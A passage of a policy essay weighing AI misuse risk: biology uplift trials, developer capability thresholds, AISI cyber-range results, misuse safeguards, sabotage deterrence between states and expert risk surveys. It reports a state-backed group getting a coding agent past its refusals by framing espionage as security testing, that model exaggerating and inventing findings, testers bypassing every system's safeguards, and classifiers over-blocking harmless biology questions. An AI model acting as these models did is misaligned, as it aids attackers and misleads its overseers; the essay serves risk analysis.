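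Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that someone with AI help was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true ratio was between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely, but they estimated an 85.5% chance that it helped. Other results also pointed to a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

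Modest gains could compound, since a 1.4-fold gain at each of five independent steps would produce more than a fivefold gain overall. The trial found no clear evidence of this. Its estimated gain for the three core tasks together was 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But the trial could easily have missed such an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the low rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

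The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst case, partly because users were still learning how to use the models well. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

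The trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests. The models did badly at helping with DNA assembly because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models can correct these errors of analysis without users becoming more skilled with their hands. More than half of the people with no AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because of tacit knowledge.

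On tasks done entirely at a computer, the effect was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models from about the same period were 4.16 times more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison is rough, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The study also had only 57 participants, who knew whether they were using AI. Even so, the gap between this result and the laboratory trial's is large enough to suggest that models were helping much more with steps done at a computer than with physical ones.

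The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. That gap could narrow if users became more skilled or if future models took less skill to use.

Some researchers think the laboratory barrier is lower than the trial suggests. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis, which argues that people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge and found that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a known virus from commercially ordered DNA. This does not show that a novice could follow the instructions, which is what Hong and colleagues tested. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In one set of experiments that Chan and colleagues report, a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model.

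The British government has made a stronger claim than the trial evidence supports. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed among its headline findings that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The headline finding does not include a figure for the size of the effect. It is consistent with AI helping on some tasks, such as growing cells, but Hong and colleagues did not find that AI enabled novices to complete the whole procedure.

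### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy that sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. They publish their findings in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the levels "High" and "Critical". Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses CB-1 and CB-2 (CB for "chemical and biological").

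| Level | Who the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Create known threats capable of severe harm |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain known weapons, and use them, with potentially catastrophic results |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; a model also qualifies if it can do all the engineering itself |
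| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Develop and use new weapons without the rare specialists they would otherwise need |

In June 2025, OpenAI executives warned that they expected coming models to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI was taking the precaution of treating GPT-6 Astra as High. Astra exceeded the warning threshold on three of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and knowledge, though OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. The fourth test asks how to repair faulty versions of published procedures. Astra scored about 45%, below the threshold of 54% (the level of a strong human expert), even when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. The High rating therefore means that OpenAI could not safely rule out the danger,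 and nobody has shown that a novice with Astra can make a weapon.

Anthropic handled CB-1 in much the same way. It released one underlying model to the public with safeguards as Fable 5, and offers the same model to vetted users as Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, but treated it as though it had because the model could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic has since applied CB-1 protections to Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, making them normal for its leading models.

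CB-2 was a closer call. The strongest evidence for crossing this threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Independent graders thought the plans would have taken people without AI between 40 and 95 working days. Six pairs is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a model can sometimes stand in for a specialist.

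In other tests, however, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model was good at combining published knowledge, but it rarely produced new ideas and was overconfident. It sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and make it more likely to succeed. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would have worked.

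A developer that sets its own threshold, tests its own model and announces the result is not a neutral judge. Anthropic had also recently changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but read literally, the new wording sets a higher threshold, and the system card's finding about speeding up expert teams is close to the old threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found no automated CB-2 test introduced since May 2026.

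Together, the trial and the system cards change the assessment of who is dangerous. Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model, so a malicious trained biologist may gain more than an equally malicious novice. Trained biologists are far rarer than novices, but each starts much closer to success.

### A spying campaign run mostly by a model

Evidence of misuse for cyberattacks comes from real use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a control system around Anthropic's coding agent and presented the work to the model as defensive security testing. The model then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80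 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points.

The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and breached only a few. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Their tools were unsophisticated and mostly open-source. The campaign was new in how much routine work the group could hand over to the model and how many targets it could pursue at once.

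The estimates come from Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI developers in general advertise the dangers of their products partly to attract investment. Even if the estimates are roughly right, the case only partly fits the misuse argument. The attackers were professionals, so the model mainly saved them labour rather than giving them a skill they lacked. They were also stealing information rather than killing people.

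The attackers in this campaign got past the model's refusals with a false story, but Anthropic could detect them because they were using its hosted service. If they had been running their own copy of the weights, Anthropic would have seen none of their activity.

### Attacks on practice networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

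Woodward and Rogoyski report that, as of March 2026, no publicly available model had completed a simulated company attack of this kind, though the best could get more than halfway for about £65 an attempt. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, finished in 1 of 10 attempts.

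The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, so it is more relevant than a simulated office network to the attack on the electricity grid that the Gladstone report warns of. But it is still a small test network, and bringing down part of a real grid would require getting through many different systems while their operators tried to stop the attack.

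AISI also measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends. The exact pace is uncertain, since only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

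These ranges were limited as evidence because nobody was defending them and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In April AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It then built harder ranges, and in December it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security and no route that the builders deliberately left open. The goal was to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems.

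Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Given only the goal, the models had to do original security research, including building and repairing their own tools. AISI spent five months preparing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and said the models solved it "the first time we used it".

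The result supports OpenAI's earlier judgement, made in September, that Astra was the first of its models to reach its Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real and critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy test, which an outside body ran, is close to the second condition.

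The test was still a simulation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there was no security team to respond, and one important Windows protection did not work. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. For these reasons, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. AISI thinks the models are probably stronger than the test showed, because better tools or human guidance would help them.

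The low price matters almost as much to the misuse argument as the success rate. Many criminals who could never hire a team of experts could afford an attack that takes days and costs a few hundred dollars. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and an attacker would first have to get past the safeguards or obtain the weights.

### How the same ability helps defenders

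Attackers and software companies do the same work to find a flaw in software. But the company can usually examine the original code, run the model on it before release, and release a fix to every user at once. Attackers can't use the flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Software companies can use such findings to repair the flaws, but attackers who have the same findings can break in before the repairs are made.

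Defenders gain most if they get a capable model early and can act on what it finds. AISI reports that defenders have already used recent models to make significant advances in finding security flaws. Fixing flaws is harder, and Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that models are finding them faster than organisations can fix them. A hospital, for example, may have equipment that it cannot take out of service or that the manufacturer no longer updates.

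In August, Woodward and Rogoyski also argued that AI was making known weaknesses easier to exploit at scale, but was not yet helping attackers break into networks with sound basic security. Zero Energy has weakened that argument, with the reservations already given. Haigh thinks the test network may even be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He advises taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, dealing with flaws within hours instead of days, watching constantly for intruders and practising recovery. He acknowledged that none of this was new, but most of it works against human hackers too, so an organisation loses little by following it even if the fears about AI prove exaggerated.

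Chan and colleagues point out that the technologies that could help somebody design a pathogen also speed up work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. In the rice exercise, pairs of people produced in two days a plan that might otherwise have taken months, but somebody would still have to develop the resistant rice, test it and get it to farmers. During an epidemic, the disease keeps spreading while people do that sort of work. Early access to a model therefore helps defenders less in biology than in computing, which makes it more important to stop an attacker at an earlier step.

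### Keeping capabilities from malicious users

Nearly all users of these models are harmless, so a response to misuse has to pick out the few who are not. Providers of hosted access can do this in several ways. Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5 that screen for dangerous biology and chemistry requests. In its own apps, flagged requests go to an older, weaker model. It is also introducing a programme that lets vetted biologists use the full abilities of Mythos 5. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to hacking. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but will not write attacks, and trusted users will eventually be able to do more through a programme called Daybreak.

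Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. Anthropic admits that it prioritised wide coverage to launch sooner, and says it will make detection more precise. False alarms deprive people such as students and doctors of some help, and a vetting programme is only a partial remedy because small laboratories and people outside well-known institutions may find it harder to qualify.

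Some dangerous requests also get through. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from mid-2025 models, despite the safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that AISI's testers could get round the protections of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. A delay of hours would not stop a determined expert, but it might stop an impulsive amateur, and it gives the provider longer to notice. Checks outside the model add further obstacles, since an attacker who has talked a chatbot into helping may still have to get an order for DNA past the company that makes the DNA.

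All these controls on use depend on the provider keeping the weights to itself. Anthropic says a determined, highly sophisticated and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it does not think such states are making this a priority. Anthropic's security is meant to stop weaker attackers, who are also the main concern of the misuse argument.

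The danger of misuse therefore gives governments a reason to require developers to secure the weights of models that cross a serious threshold and to screen the people who use their most dangerous abilities. It is also a reason not to publish those weights, to the extent that publication would give attackers something they could not already get. It is a poor reason to withhold a model from everyone, since that would deprive the hospitals, software companies and vaccine researchers who would use it for defence. A ban on general access would make more sense if screening failed so often that attackers could get the dangerous abilities almost as easily as honest users.

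## Conflict between states

Governments may also want to keep capable models from one another because they fear a war between great powers. Such a war would probably not cause extinction, but it could be a catastrophe. AI could lead to war in several ways, and a policy that blocks one may make another more likely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes these dangers and proposes a plan for managing them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

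### A lead that lasts

The first state to build a far stronger AI system might gain a permanent military advantage over all others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, leaving its rivals defenceless. They compare the rivals' position to that of the Aztecs facing the conquistadors.

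The advantage might last because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over all the work of AI research. They imagine one system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. At that rate, the six-month American lead that MIRI's researchers assume would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

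The most obvious precedent suggests that a lead in AI may not let one state dominate the others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. An AI system, unlike a bomb, might help design the next weapon, but the case for a lasting lead depends on fully automated research, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

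### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to attack while it still can. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. The rising state may sincerely promise to treat its rival well, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the advantage.

Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance once its rival finishes a new AI system, and that the damage from fighting would be as bad for it as a 20-point drop in its chance of winning. War today is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to the state. War later would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the state could no longer credibly threaten to fight and would have to accept whatever its rival offered. If it expects that offer to be worth less than 30, it does better to attack now.

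Nuclear weapons increase the damage a state would suffer from fighting. Once that damage exceeds 50, war today is a losing choice as well. A nuclear-armed state in this position would probably look for an option short of war, such as sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Frightened people clearly do consider preventive war, but neither attack took place, and the United States ended up letting both rivals build the bomb.

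### Weaker nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works when each side can absorb an attack and still strike back. Countries protect that ability by hiding weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, AI might make the hidden weapons easy to find, or make missile defences good enough to stop the few that survived a first strike. It might also generate deceptions so elaborate that leaders could not tell what their opponents were doing. A government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that its weapons were exposed could decide to use them early.

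These weapons are hypothetical. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme of the Cold War, failed to produce an impermeable shield despite heavy spending. AI may succeed where that programme failed, but the ideas for defeating nuclear weapons, though plausible, are still far from working systems.

A more immediate concern is that governments are already bringing AI into military decisions. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) cites an official Chinese paper from 2021 that warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers the final decision, but a president with ten minutes to respond may have little information except an AI system's interpretation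 of the warning signals.

### Accidents and unknown attackers

A war could also start because one side mistakes an accident for an attack or blames the wrong attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that attacks carried out with AI may be harder to trace, which could tempt states to attack when they expect to escape blame, and could raise the risk of escalation between great powers.

If the agents in the July 2026 intrusion had belonged to a Chinese company and their target had been an American electricity supplier, officials in Washington would have had to decide whether this was an attack by China when even the agents' developer did not know what had happened.

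Attackers with their own copy of a model's weights would be even harder to identify, because no provider would have a record of what they did.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warns that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. AI accidents have begun to happen, but Liao says there are still no concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

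### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep states from racing for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Under MAIM, a state has little reason to seek dominance through AI because it knows its rivals would disable the project before it was finished.

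Rivals would have a motive for sabotage whether or not they expected the project to work. If the developers lost control of their system, everyone would be in danger. If they kept control, they could use it against everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, since sabotage is fairly easy and protecting a project is very hard. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

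1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Sabotage is easy to hide because training runs often go wrong on their own. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but not from hackers or disloyal employees. Construction would take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

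States would have to work to maintain the standoff. Each side would have to know that the other was ready to sabotage a dangerous project, and understand the escalation ladder well enough not to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Data centres would have to stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying them. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained exposed to retaliation. States would also improve their cyberweapons to avoid needing missiles, and build large data centres far from cities in case of a missile strike.

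States would need a way to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot business. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a project's code and report only whether it broke the rules. States would also have to keep large numbers of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats might not deter.

They don't intend the standoff to last for decades. As relations improved, states could let an intelligence recursion proceed slowly under international supervision and share the benefits. They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect militaries to ignore, and to an American national project seeking a monopoly. China could watch such a project from space and would have strong reason to attack it.

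### Would sabotage keep the peace?

Deterrence works best when both sides can recognise the forbidden act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but it is not obvious which training run or research programme would count as a bid for dominance. The escalation ladder sets out how a state might respond, but not what should trigger the response. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one that no single solution will settle. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand inspections from each other.

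Progress is also hard to observe. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or automating research. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would take only one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Such spying would reveal what the staff knew, but it might not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in July, because the company's own leaders had missed its significance. Inspection by AI might help, though even its proposers call it speculative.

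The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the advantage of striking first. Under mutual assured destruction, an attacker gains nothing by striking first because the victim can still retaliate, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a first strike can work because the aim is to stop a project before it finishes. A government that doesn't know how close its rival is to finishing may decide that striking too early is safer than striking too late. An intelligence recursion would make this worse by leaving less time to find out.

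*Superintelligence Strategy* says covert cyberattacks can delay a rival's AI project with "minimal diplomatic fallout", but it warns that untraceable attacks raise the risk of escalation. Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent if the victim thinks its training run failed on its own.

Barnett and Scher, who favour a coordinated halt, gave a world of mutual sabotage their highest rating for the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states will break any treaty for a halt that isn't backed by the threat of force. The two positions overlap, since the MIRI agreement would also let its members disrupt a forbidden project. But MIRI's researchers want states to agree on rules before anyone resorts to sabotage, which seems safer if governments can agree on rules at all. In their case for MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues explain convincingly why a frightened state would want to attack a rival's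 project, but their claim that the result would be stable is much less convincing.

### Keeping AI from terrorists

Threats of sabotage have little effect on people who have no large AI project to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose countering terrorists and other rogue actors through nonproliferation, which they divide into compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could help monitor them. When an owner declared a chip dead, someone would verify that it had been taken out of use. A chip could also use the time signals take to reach it to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it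 was in the wrong country. Another option is a chip that needs regular permission from its supplier to keep working.

Information security means protecting weights and important research ideas from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately do not aim to stop the most capable states from stealing them. They say that trying to do so could take years, would force out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They think that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing them. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

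AI security covers safeguards on models that people can use, such as refusals, filters and identity checks for researchers who need dangerous capabilities. Governments would have to test these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather make developers legally liable than license them, because the best safeguards may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

This kind of nonproliferation is narrower than the term often suggests, because several "responsible" states would have models that could help make weapons. China might cooperate in keeping such models from everyone else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure Russia's nuclear and chemical materials, since neither government wanted terrorists to get them. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues' example of chip smuggling is a company in Singapore that illegally sends its chips on to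 China. A government could use the same register of chips to stop terrorists or to hold back a rival, and the rival could not easily tell which the government intended.

### The United States and China

The American government has been trying to slow China's AI development while also reassuring China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. He called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

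This policy has serious arguments in its favor. If someone is going to gain a lasting advantage, Americans and their allies would rather it were the United States. Having fewer chips could also slow China's work on AI that threatens the American nuclear deterrent. A longer lead might give American companies time to be careful, although nothing requires them to use it that way.

To China's government, the same lead looks like the danger. In the earlier example, the state attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 50% to 10%, and a successful policy of denial could cause such a fall. The worst outcome might be a policy that partly works, leaving China far enough behind to be afraid but still strong enough to attack.

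China has so far responded with trade measures. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to the November rules, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero on China's need to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that on 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but also insisted on a balance of power in the region that favoured Washington.

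Nothing in these events suggests that chip controls have brought war closer. The two militaries had more contact in November, meeting in Washington on crisis communication and in Shanghai on dangerous encounters at sea. But this is weak evidence about preventive attack, which the theory predicts only when one side thinks the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Denying China chips may also become less effective over time. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind.

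The danger of war is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to deny chips or models to China. Denial would be easier to defend if it came with measures that reduced Chinese fears, such as inspections or limits that also applied to American companies. The same danger is a better reason to keep powerful models from small groups that could start a crisis in another country's name. China has its own reasons to support such a restriction.

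### The dialogue that began in 2026

The US and China have discussed keeping powerful AI models from non-state actors. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

China and the United States discussed AI in September during wider trade negotiations held in the United States. China's commerce ministry considers these talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments agreed to hold another round by the end of November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue",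 after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same agreement without using that name.

On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreement does not limit what either country can build, and Lonergan points out that it also has no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks it is better judged as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other.

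A warning channel between the United States and China could help with accidents and unknown attackers, because a quick message might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It would do much less to calm a state that feared a rival's lasting advantage. A government also can't warn about something its companies haven't noticed, and the July intrusion went unnoticed for days. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

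Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major military actions", and VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. If both sides honour the agreement, it goes further than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but an oral promise described by one side is a weak basis for relying on the other in a crisis.

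The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is not publicly clear what, if anything, it produced.

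## How probable the harm must be before a government acts

The second premise of the argument for restriction is that AI is likely enough to cause human extinction, a mass-casualty attack or a war that the state should act. Showing that these disasters are possible is not enough, because governments reasonably ignore many possible disasters. Advocates often support the premise with a number, such as a 10% chance of human extinction, and nearly all such numbers come from asking experts what they think.

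### What AI researchers answered

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues took part. Many of them gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned them one of three wordings:

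| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median in the last row, for losing control of AI, is twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a specific cause seems to make the outcome feel more likely, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate in mind.

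Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The answers as a whole changed less than that. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the new survey. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. The mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%.

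The wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. Respondents' median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. For the automation of every occupation, it was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects and the selection of participants among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

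Selection bias could matter a lot here, since only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the previous survey, which had a 15% response rate. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. In 2023 the invitations described the subject only vaguely and offered a $50 reward, and her team looked for signs of bias and found no large one. These precautions are sensible, but they can't show how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

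The average answer can depend heavily on who is asked. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard that was asked a nearly identical question before the event began.

Other gaps in the sample may lower the figure. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found, in interviews with 25 researchers, that academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the frontier companies.

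The respondents disagreed about whether slower AI progress would be better. When AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A person can estimate a 10% risk of disaster and still think that slowing down would make things worse.

### Where forecasters and experts part ways

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. It was designed to make participants think harder than they would in a survey. They worked in teams over several months, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because no one could be rewarded in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, FRI rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting what the others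 would say.

In a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

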